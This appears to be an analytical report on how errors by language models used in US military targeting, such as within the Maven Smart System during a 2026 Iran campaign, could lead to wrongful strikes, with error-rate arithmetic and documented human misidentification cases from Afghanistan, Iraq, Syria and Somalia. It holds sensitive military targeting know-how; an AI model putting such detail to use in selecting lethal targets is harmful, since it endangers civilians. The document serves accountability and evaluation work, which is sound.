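# Measuring how errors by language models carry through to wrongful military targeting

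## How targets are chosen and where language models enter

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, with which weapon and to what end. Armed forces do this through a sequence of steps called the targeting chain, which runs from collecting intelligence to approving, carrying out and assessing a strike. Most of these steps now involve software. In 2017, the US military began using programs that recognise objects in drone footage, and in late 2024 it added large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and Grok. Such programs are part of decision-support systems, which gather information or recommend actions while a person formally decides.

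A proposed target is a person, object or place that someone or some program has put forward for attack and that no commander has yet approved. If it is not a military target, the proposal is a misidentification. Wrongful targeting occurs when a commander approves a misidentified target or a crew strikes it. It does not include incidental harm, which falls on civilians near a target that the attacker identified correctly. A language model can contribute to a misidentification without choosing the target, for instance by producing a summary that omits the one report placing a school at the address. Any estimate of the model's share in wrongful targeting therefore has to start with where in the chain its output goes and who checks it there.

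### From a commander's request to a damage report

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the American version of the chain in a public document, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). This version has six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

The joint force commander, the officer in charge of an operation across the services, starts it by setting objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. In practice the commander asks for options in a given scenario, and an intelligence directorate answers with a database of thousands of possible targets. That is how Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* describes it, in an account that Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* follows. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.)

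Target development builds that database. Analysts break an enemy system, such as air defence, into components and work down to a single radar site or runway. For each possible target they open an electronic target folder, which holds intelligence, operational details and legal information, and they must cite their sources in it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as the place to show that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store. As the folder fills up, the target moves from a list of nominations to a list of candidates and, after validation, to the joint target list. A target that commanders may attack only under certain conditions goes on a restricted list instead.

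Staff also keep a no-strike list of places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. They are supposed to update it continuously, because the list protects a building only if the building is on it and the entry is current. The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 drew wide attention to this weakness.

Intelligence agencies may then vet a candidate, checking whether it is what its target folder describes. Vetting is optional, and the result does not bind the commander. The commander asks for it where the risk of mischaracterisation is high or where a site may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting everything, because that would overload the agencies and take attention from the risky cases. Validation is the general rule, in which a board or similar body checks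 candidates against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. But if a target has not been vetted, the board may have little to go on except the folder used to make the case for it.

Next, specialists known as weaponeers match weapons to targets and estimate the damage each would do. Trained staff also estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. That estimate mostly concerns what surrounds the target, so even a careful one can leave a misidentification undetected. Military lawyers advise throughout on the law of war and the rules of engagement.

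Staff usually compile the nominated targets into a draft list in order of priority, which the commander approves, rejects or changes. Targets whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold go to the defense secretary or the president for approval. If much time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns. The units that receive the orders then plan their missions, and before firing they are supposed to confirm that the target's location and identity match the plan.

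The last phase is combat assessment. The Joint Chiefs name four outputs: battle damage, munitions effectiveness, collateral damage, and recommendations on whether to attack again. None of these establishes whether the target was correctly identified, so a strike that destroys the wrong building can still rate well on the first two. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to calculate an error rate, because misidentifications have to be discovered outside routine reporting, such as through press reports or a special investigation.

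### Prepared targets and targets that turn up

All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which the force knows that a target exists and plans an action against it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These may be known targets that were not scheduled for attack in that cycle, or they may be unexpected.

The Joint Chiefs set out six shorter steps for dynamic targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means locating the target and positively identifying it. The fourth step, "target", includes the validation that a board would otherwise perform over days, along with the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the approval. The crew of a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete nearly the whole sequence with much less coordination. The Joint Chiefs want the same general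 rigour in both kinds of targeting, but concede that analysts might describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike.

Prepared and dynamic targeting are open to somewhat different mistakes. A prepared target can stay in a database for years while the building changes hands, whereas a dynamic target is examined afresh but only briefly. Testing a language model in only one of these situations therefore reveals little about how it would perform in the other.

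In both, Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its object is a military one. The United States has signed the protocol without ratifying it, but its doctrine also requires every target to comply with the law of war, and analysts may treat a target as fully developed only when they have enough intelligence to meet the legal requirements. In a separate manual on target development, the Joint Chiefs warn that a failure of due diligence can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) brought that manual to public notice. How much checking Article 57 requires depends on what is feasible, and software can change that. Software that collects every record on a building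 within seconds makes more checking feasible, but software that proposes targets faster than people can read the folders makes less feasible for each target.

### Language models and the image recognition that came before them

A large language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This training enables it to answer questions, summarise, translate, draft text and write code. The Brennan Center classes Claude as a foundation model, meaning a model trained on massive datasets for general tasks.

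The image-recognition models that the Pentagon adopted first are narrower than language models. Developers often train or adjust them on military imagery for a specific task, such as finding vehicles in satellite pictures. The models label regions of an image, for example marking one as a truck. An evaluator can test them on pictures whose contents are already known and count the wrong labels.

A language model's output is usually prose, or a list with reasons attached. The model can invent a detail, drop a caveat, treat a ten-year-old record as current, or rank a weakly supported target above a well-supported one. Several different summaries of the same folder may all be acceptable, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as an error before counting any. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debate about "military AI" wrongly lumps different types of system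 together, because criticisms of one type do not always apply to another. Error rates do not always carry over either, and how well a vision model finds tanks is almost no guide to how faithfully a language model condenses an intelligence report.

However, the two kinds of model do work in series. Once a vision model's label enters a database, a language model can receive it as text, and the label may then look like an established fact.

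### The Maven Smart System

The most important place where this happens is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Much of what outsiders know about the present system comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank that had access to unpublished Palantir documents.

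Maven displays data from many sources on a single map. Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. The feeds include drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. Vision models mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box, and human analysts are supposed to review the labels. A user can then select a detected object, compare the aircraft or missiles available to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Palantir lists "target management" among the system's basic functions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a workflow that carries a request from the intelligence analyst through the chain of command to the firing unit, and then back to the analysts who examine the damage.

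Maven gets its language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to the documents CSIS reviewed, a tool called Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions on top of a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns across time. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors went into a language-model assistant that produced insights and recommended next steps, so a false detection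 could feed directly into a recommendation.

Some of the evidence for these functions is weaker because it comes from sales demonstrations, including one in 2023 that showed functions Palantir was still planning. But the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has officially stated that it provides generative AI models inside Maven.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Having one system is convenient for users, but an error in a shared record can reach many more of them.

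### Speed and staffing

Probasco found that in exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer connected with the corps told C4ISRNET in 2024 that passing a target along now takes under a minute.

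These results predate the wide use of language models in Maven. The only figure for the models' own contribution comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for her book on the project. The official said that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further factor of five. This is one person's estimate, and it covers only speed.

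In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The time spent checking each target remains unpublished, and it cannot be calculated from these strike rates because staff can prepare and validate a deliberate target long before a war starts.

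Sources disagree about whether this speed reduces accuracy. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, and there is a decent argument for this. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software takes over the gathering, people could in principle spend much longer checking whether a target is real. Defense One, however, concludes from the Minab strike that targets came faster than humans could validate them. CSIS's evidence is about productivity, Defense One's is a single case, and neither source compares the number of errors before and after targeting sped up.

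### What Claude and Grok did

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Hours before the Iran war began, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude after the order.

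Accounts differ on what Claude did there. The *Washington Post*, in a report partly reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), described Claude as embedded in Maven and used daily across most of the military. Two unnamed sources told the paper, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian, that while planners were preparing for a possible attack, Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The *Wall Street Journal* listed Claude's uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) similarly describes commanders using the combined system to generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or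 missile batteries, and getting new lists within minutes once damage reports arrive.

Defense One, by contrast, says that Claude does not directly recommend targets, but helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and serves as a sophisticated interface for the human operator. It reasons partly that Maven fused data and assessed damage before language models existed, and that Palantir's platform offered other AI models before Claude arrived. This shows that Maven can run without Claude, but not what Claude did once it was there. On that point, Defense One relies on Joshi.

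The two accounts may be closer than they look. The *Post*'s sources did not separate Maven's contributions from Claude's. Suppose a planner asks for the most important missile sites in a province. Other modules hold the detections and the database entries, while the language model interprets the request, retrieves the entries and writes them up in order. An observer could fairly call the model an interface or say that the system suggested and ranked targets. Either way, the model's output affects which sites the planner looks at first and what the planner reads about them. The distinction matters when investigators ask which component put a wrong entry on the list.

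It is even harder to tell whether language models perform other functions. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Guardian* report that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, but does not make clear whether a language model does either. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists AI-assisted tasks from data fusion to collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessment, and notes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

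According to the US Department of Justice, Elon Musk's company xAI has a model, Grok, that through Maven enabled US forces to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The claim appears in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. The government filed the motion that June, asking the court to dismiss an environmental lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP had brought against xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres.

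The headlines claimed more than that sentence supports. As quoted by AFP in a story carried by Space War, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, the declaration credits Maven, not Grok, with enabling the strikes, and praises Grok's contribution to efficiency. The filing does not specify what task Grok performed. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) points out that it does not describe the model as making battlefield decisions, and Asia Times notes that Stanley identified none of the 2,000 targets. The government was also arguing that xAI's power supply mattered to national security, so it had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance.

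The filing also conflicts with CSIS, which wrote in the spring of 2026 that Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions "to date" and that it was unclear which other models would join. Perhaps Grok was added later in the campaign, or the two models ran at the same time for a while. The passages quoted from the declaration do not specify which 96 hours Stanley meant, so they cannot resolve the conflict. The public record therefore does not show which language model was running for a particular strike in the war, or what it produced.

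### Four measures of error

Discussions of targeting errors often become confused because people use one percentage to answer several different questions. Four terms distinguish these questions, and an invented example shows how the terms are related.

Suppose a system examines 10,000 buildings in a city, 500 of which are military. The base rate, the share of all cases that are what the system is looking for, is 5 percent. The system finds 450 of the 500 military buildings and wrongly marks 190 of the 9,500 civilian buildings as military. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks as targets, is therefore 2 percent.

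The commander sees a list of 640 buildings, of which 190 are civilian. The false-discovery rate, the share of marked buildings that are not targets, is 190 out of 640, or about 30 percent. The 2 percent and the 30 percent describe the same 190 mistakes. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 2 percent figure, but people living in the marked buildings have more reason to care about the 30 percent.

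A human reviewer then removes 152 of the 190 wrong entries from the list. The catch rate, the share of wrong proposed targets that a check stops, is 80 percent. If the reviewer rejects none of the correct entries, 488 buildings remain, of which 38, about 8 percent, are civilian.

The base rate has a strong effect on all this. With the same system and the same reviewer in a city where only 100 of the 10,000 buildings are military, the results get much worse:

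| | 500 military buildings | 100 military buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 1% |
| Military buildings marked | 450 | 90 |
| Civilian buildings marked (false-positive rate 2%) | 190 | 198 |
| False-discovery rate | 30% | 69% |
| Civilian buildings left after review (catch rate 80%) | 38 | about 40 |
| Civilian share of the approved list | 8% | 31% |

If b is the base rate, s the share of real targets that the system finds and f the false-positive rate, the false-discovery rate is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]. As real targets become rarer, false alarms make up more of the list, even if the software has not changed. This can happen during a campaign, once the obvious military sites are gone and planners keep asking for more targets.

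A language model can change several of these numbers at once. If it misreads an old record, more civilian buildings get onto the list. If it also writes the summary that the reviewer relies on, the catch rate may fall for those buildings, because the reviewer is checking the model's error against the model's own summary.

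## How often people misidentify targets without a language model

People misidentified targets before language models were used in targeting, so an evaluator has to compare a model's errors with theirs. Most of the public evidence concerns American operations in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Somalia between 2009 and 2021. Misidentification played a part in 4 percent to about half of the incidents in which US forces are known to have harmed civilians, depending on the war and on who studied the incidents. Nobody has published the figure most needed for a comparison, the share of all strikes that hit the wrong target. The available baseline covers people working without language models but sometimes with other software, since image recognition was already in use from 2017.

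### What to count, and out of how many

Larry Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013) traces most civilian casualties to either collateral damage or misidentification. Lewis is an analyst who worked with the US Defense Department on civilian casualties for more than a decade.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) further divides misidentification into misperception and misassociation. Misperception means taking civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave. Misassociation means attaching correct information about a real target to the wrong people, as when a drone crew following a fighter's car switches to a family's car without noticing. A language model that merges the records of two men with the same name would be making a misassociation.

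Separating misidentification from collateral damage matters because the two have different remedies. A more precise bomb reduces collateral damage, but it doesn't protect a family whose house was mistaken for a target.

An error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per target, per strike or per death. Suppose a force attacks ten targets. Nine are enemy positions, where 19 strikes kill 18 fighters. The tenth is a farmhouse misidentified as an enemy position, where one strike kills a family of 12. The mistake accounts for one of the ten targets (10 percent), one of the 20 strikes (5 percent) and 12 of the 30 deaths (40 percent).

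Lewis and Ilachinski recommend tracking the share of strikes that harm civilians. Lewis applied a similar measure to classified data from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to Common Dreams (2013), he found that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude" more likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft. Neither underlying rate is public, and the comparison covers collateral damage as well as misidentification.

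Even the total count of strikes can be wrong. Small Wars Journal reports that at least 456 airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2016 were missing from the United States' open database.

### Why the true number is hard to find

Counting misidentifications requires finding out who the dead were, and often nobody does. The count then depends on how the military labels unidentified people by default. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* quotes an intelligence source who leaked documents on special operations in Afghanistan. According to the source, the military recorded unknown men killed in a strike as "enemy killed in action" unless evidence proved otherwise. Under that rule, a misidentification that nobody investigates is recorded as a success.

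Something similar may have happened in Somalia. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept that all military-age males counted as legitimate targets if they were seen with suspected members of the militant group al-Shabab in areas that supported it. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) disputed this but would not describe its own standard. An internal AFRICOM document on a strike in August 2018 gives some support to Bolduc's account. AFRICOM had announced that it killed four "terrorists", but according to the document, only two of the four men appeared to be armed, and "circumstantial factors" linked three of them to al-Shabab. Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the strike and concluded that three of the dead, a businessman and two well-diggers, were civilians. AFRICOM judged the allegation not credible.

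Official investigators rarely visit the site of an incident. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School reviewed 228 US military investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reports that investigators inspected the site in 16 percent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent. AFRICOM said that it could not reach al-Shabab strongholds and had other ways to assess allegations. The access problem is real, but those other ways include the kind of aerial surveillance that may have caused the mistake.

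Records also go missing. In RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), a US officer said some data was certainly missing but could not say how much. After the military replaced the tool that stored one strike's video, an official had to fly to another country to watch it. In Afghanistan, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found reliable casualty figures starting only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

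The result is a wide gap between official and independent counts. Purkiss (2019) compared the Pentagon's figures for 2018 with those of outside organisations:

| Country | Civilian deaths, Pentagon | Civilian deaths, independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 76 | 393 (United Nations) |
| Iraq and Syria | 42 | over 800 (Airwars) |
| Somalia | 2 | 14 (Amnesty International, October 2017 to December 2018) |
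| Yemen | 0 | 8 to 15 (Bureau of Investigative Journalism) |

Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths over the whole campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), while the US-led coalition has admitted 1,437.

The independent counts are also uncertain. Airwars works largely from local news, social media and official statements, and General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition and later AFRICOM, has called many of its claims unsupported. But the Pentagon's method lowers its count, because it excludes any allegation it cannot show to be more likely true than not. Duck of Minerva (2014) summarises a report in which Lewis attributed the gap to institutional culture and estimation techniques. Neither set of totals separates misidentification from collateral damage, so even a perfect count of the dead would not show how many died because of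 misidentification.

Friendly fire is a useful comparison because an army knows who its own soldiers are. CNA (2018), from the research centre where Lewis worked, attributes 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17 percent, to friendly fire. Operators had mistaken many of these soldiers for the enemy. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that mark friendly vehicles. Their controller told them that no friendly forces were nearby, so they decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. The 17 percent is a share of American casualties, not of attacks, but it shows that misidentification can be common even when the people at risk are trying to be recognised.

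### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on people chosen for their pattern of behaviour rather than their known identity. Analysts look for behaviour they associate with fighters, such as digging beside a road that military convoys use, and infer that the people doing it are fighters.

The conduct that people mistake for hostile is often ordinary. Khan (2021), in a *New York Times* investigation based on confidential Pentagon files, describes men on motorcycles who appeared to be moving "in formation", which analysts took for the signature of an imminent attack, but who were just men on motorcycles. In Kunar province, Afghanistan, in May 2011, soldiers at an outpost that had been attacked every day for a week saw four people apparently digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore the headscarves that would have marked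 them as women. CNA records that they were girls cutting grass with sickles, and that they had used their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one and wounded four. (CNA's figures do not quite match, with four people on the ridge but five casualties.) The soldiers inferred status from conduct, as in a signature strike, but this was not one in the narrow sense of a planned attack, because they believed they were acting in self-defence.

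How much a sign proves depends on how often civilians show it too. In odds form, Bayes' rule says:

odds of fighter after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of fighters who show the sign ÷ share of civilians who show it)

Suppose that one in 100 gatherings of men in a district is a meeting of fighters. Someone opens and closes the gate for arriving cars at 80 percent of fighters' meetings and 40 percent of civilian gatherings. Seeing this doubles the odds that a gathering is a meeting of fighters, which raises the probability from 1 percent to about 2 percent. A second, unrelated sign of equal strength raises it to about 4 percent. On these invented figures, about 96 of every 100 gatherings with both signs would be civilian, though an analyst who has seen both may feel close to certain that the men are fighters.

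A September 2015 airstrike that hit two homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four civilians followed this pattern. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) quotes the military's assessment, which had classed the site as an ISIS coordination centre partly because up to seven men were outside a villa and some of them opened and closed a gate for vehicles. Nobody had seen weapons, but the assessment said their absence "would not have been considered unusual" because ISIS fighters avoided displaying them. That is a fair reason to give the absence of weapons little weight, but the assessment gave it none, even though it would have treated visible weapons as evidence of ISIS. An analyst who reasons this way can only become more confident that the site is a target. A review after the strike concluded that more video might have revealed the civilians.

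Misidentifications in signature strikes are hard to discover afterwards because there is no name to check. In April 2016 the military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian ISIS recruiter, in a strike on a house in Mosul. The strike killed four civilians, and Khan lists it among those in which the weapon missed. The military's report was shown to be false months later, when Prakash was arrested crossing from Syria into Turkey. After a signature strike, there is no named target who could be found alive, and the only evidence that the dead were fighters may be the behaviour that prompted the attack. A reviewer who watches the same video with the same assumptions is likely to reach the same conclusion.

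### Operation Haymaker

Strikes on named people leave better records, and documents leaked to The Intercept give unusually detailed figures for one such campaign. In Operation Haymaker, US special operations forces hunted members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan. Each mission targeted one person, and planners recorded a "jackpot" when the forces killed or captured that person.

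During five months of 2012, the campaign's 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military labelled as enemies, and produced 19 jackpots. The slides list a 70 percent success rate for airstrikes, which is 19 divided by 27 missions. But only 12 percent of the people killed (19 of 155) were the ones the missions were after, or 11 percent if the 155 do not include the 19, which is unclear from the slides. Over a 14-month period that includes those five months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced 35 jackpots.

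This is the origin of the widely repeated claim that nine out of ten people killed were not the intended target. The claim is accurate for those five months, but the people who were not the intended target were not necessarily civilians. In UMass Dartmouth's *Q&A on ‘The Drone Papers’ with History Professor Brian Glyn Williams* (2015), Williams argues that most of the unidentified dead were probably Taliban foot soldiers. The leaker thought the unidentified dead probably included groups of men or teenage boys killed because the target might be among them. Neither had a count, and the slides do not record who these people were.

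The 27 missions are a slightly better guide to misidentification. At least eight of the airstrikes, or 30 percent, did not kill the intended target. Some may have hit the wrong man, and in others the target may have escaped.

A strike recorded as a jackpot may still have killed the wrong person. The request to kill Qari Munib, described as a Taliban subcommander, rated confidence between nine and ten out of ten. A drone crew matched a man in a white cap to signals linked to Munib and fired, but the slide on the strike lists confirmation of his identity as pending. Days later, NATO announced that a joint Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib, but the date it gave for that operation does not match the date of the drone strike. The documents do not show whom the drone killed.

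A force can also find the man it is looking for but be wrong about whether he is a militant. Early in the war, a business rival falsely accused the timber trader Haji Matin of being a militant. US forces bombed his home and killed several members of his family, and he later became an insurgent leader. Anyone who checked only whether the bomb hit the intended house would have counted the strike as correct.

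### What Lewis and Khan found in the military's files

Starting in 2009, Lewis and his colleagues at CNA reconstructed incidents in Afghanistan one at a time, combining the military's operational records with press and civil society reports to look for recurring causes. They later did similar work on Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, and by 2022 they had examined about 2,000 incidents.

Lewis and Ilachinski found that when military operations killed civilians in Afghanistan, the target itself was civilian "about half the time." Commanders had assumed that civilians died mainly because they were near real targets, and Lewis and Ilachinski blame this assumption for the failure of the military's early efforts to reduce casualties, between 2006 and 2008. After the international force changed its guidance on the basis of CNA's analysis, civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. The drop gives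 their explanation some support, although the new measures also addressed collateral damage.

CNA's 2018 publication applies the figure of one half to casualties, while Lewis and Ilachinski apply it to incidents. The two shares would be equal only if misidentification harmed as many people per incident, on average, as the other kind of error. In 2013, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis called misidentification the primary cause but gave no percentage. Lewis wrote or co-wrote all three publications, so they do not independently confirm one another, and none of them includes the incident data needed to recalculate the share. Lawfare has cited the figure alongside the 2,000 incidents in the debate over AI and mistaken attacks, but those incidents come from several wars, and the figure covers only Afghanistan.

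The figure of one half also covers much more than planned strikes. Many misidentifications in Afghanistan happened when soldiers fired in what they believed was self-defence, for example at a driver who did not stop at a checkpoint. Nobody had prepared a target folder, and the soldier had little time to decide. A model that summarises intelligence for a targeting board does a different job, so one half is the wrong baseline for its error rate.

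Khan's material is closer to that job because it concerns only airstrikes. She sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible, meaning that the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Khan and her colleagues read the files for recurring causes. They also visited the sites of 60 credible cases, and in 35 of them they located the exact point of impact and interviewed survivors or witnesses.

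In the military's own files, misidentification was involved in only 4 percent of the credible cases. More than half involved one or two civilians who entered the target area after the weapon was already on its way. At the sites the *Times* visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

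These percentages represent few incidents. Four percent of 216 is about nine cases. Seventeen percent is about ten cases if the base is all 60 sites, and six if it is the 35 where the reporters could work fully. Even if those 35 were a random sample, six cases would be compatible with a true share from about 8 to 33 percent. The reporters could go only where access and surviving witnesses allowed, so the sample was not random, and part of the difference between 4 and 17 percent may come from which sites they reached.

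Still, it makes sense that visits would turn up more misidentifications, because the military interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the cases in the files, and aerial video seldom shows that a dead man was a civilian. The worst example is Tokhar, in northern Syria, where special operations forces bombed what they believed were ISIS staging areas in July 2016 and reported 85 fighters killed. Khan found that they had hit houses where villagers were sheltering for the night, and that more than 120 people had died.

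The files probably understate the problem in another way. About 1,100 of the assessments ended in a finding of "noncredible", but reporters on the ground have repeatedly found that civilians did die in such cases. A unit that believes it killed only fighters has little reason to report itself, so misidentifications may be especially common among the cases it dismisses. Hathaway and Khan reviewed only the credible cases, and they think their review probably undercounts mistakes for this reason.

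Lewis's figure of one half and Khan's 4 to 17 percent can both be right because they describe different wars, and Lewis's includes ground troops firing at close range. Neither figure is a share of all strikes.

### How an early belief survived later checks

The targeting chain contains several checks, and a wrong belief leads to a wrongful strike only if all of them fail to catch it. Three strikes show how that happens. They are well documented because they caused a scandal or a lawsuit, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

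In February 2010, a US special forces team in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, was waiting for daylight when it received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they carried the attackers. CNA describes the incident, drawing on *Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis, 2014).

The crew watched the convoy for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, a pickup truck joined them, and the passengers stopped to pray. The convoy moved away until it was about 12 kilometres from the American team. A group on its way to attack would be unlikely to drive so far in the wrong direction, but the crew kept to its first interpretation.

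Imagery analysts at another location were watching the same video. Their descriptions were generally less aggressive than the crew's, and they reported children. But the analysts could communicate with the team on the ground only through the Predator crew, and the report of children never reached the people deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped only when their pilots saw people running away in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear.

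The analysts had seen the children, so one of the checks had worked. The warning was lost when someone summarized their observations for the commander, a task the military now gives to language models. Evaluators therefore have at least one human failure to compare against when they test whether a model drops caveats more often than people do.

A special operations task force had spent months developing a target near El Buur, in central Somalia. On 1 April 2018, its members watched people get into a pickup truck and logged each "ADM", or adult male. They recorded Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a lift, as a single adult male. This account comes from a Pentagon investigation that The Intercept (2023) obtained and compared with the accounts of relatives and Somali officials.

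The team disagreed about whether the truck held four or five people. It should have taken this as a warning that it could not see the passengers well enough to identify them. It fired anyway, then saw what it took to be one survivor running from the truck. This was Luul, carrying Mariam, and a second missile killed them both. After the strike, the team's most experienced analyst replayed the footage repeatedly and counted six people in the truck, while Somali officials told The Intercept that there had been seven.

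The strike does not fit neatly into either of Lewis's categories. Somali sources said that several of the men in the truck did belong to al-Shabab, so the harm that the first missile did to other passengers might count as incidental. The team then aimed the second missile at a woman and a child, whom they had misidentified as a man. A database that allows only one cause per incident would have to leave out one of these.

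The investigator called time "the biggest factor". The team felt under pressure to strike quickly, although the unredacted pages do not include the reason, and some members had no experience of analysing live video. He found that the strike had complied with the rules and that the procedures had not caused the error, but he recommended reminding each shift that accuracy matters more than speed. The day after the strike, AFRICOM announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. AFRICOM took a year to correct this publicly and blamed a reporting error for the delay.

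**Kabul, August 2021.** During the withdrawal from Afghanistan, US forces were looking for a member of the local branch of ISIS who they believed was driving a car loaded with explosives. They instead followed an aid worker for an American charity. According to Hathaway and Khan, a later military investigation listed what observers had taken as evidence of a plot: the man was "gingerly loading" a package into the car, he stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened and shut a gate behind the car. A drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, as he pulled in at his family's home.

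Each new observation fitted what the observers already believed, but people handle all sorts of packages carefully, and most drivers in Kabul that month had reason to stop at a Taliban checkpoint. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) notes the Air Force inspector general's finding that a lack of high-resolution video played a role. Sharper video might have revealed the children, but the observers had seen the loading clearly enough to describe it as "gingerly" and were mistaken about what it meant.

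Officials first said the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The *New York Times* established that the strike had killed ten members of one family, and the Pentagon then admitted the error. PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* reports that the military held nobody accountable.

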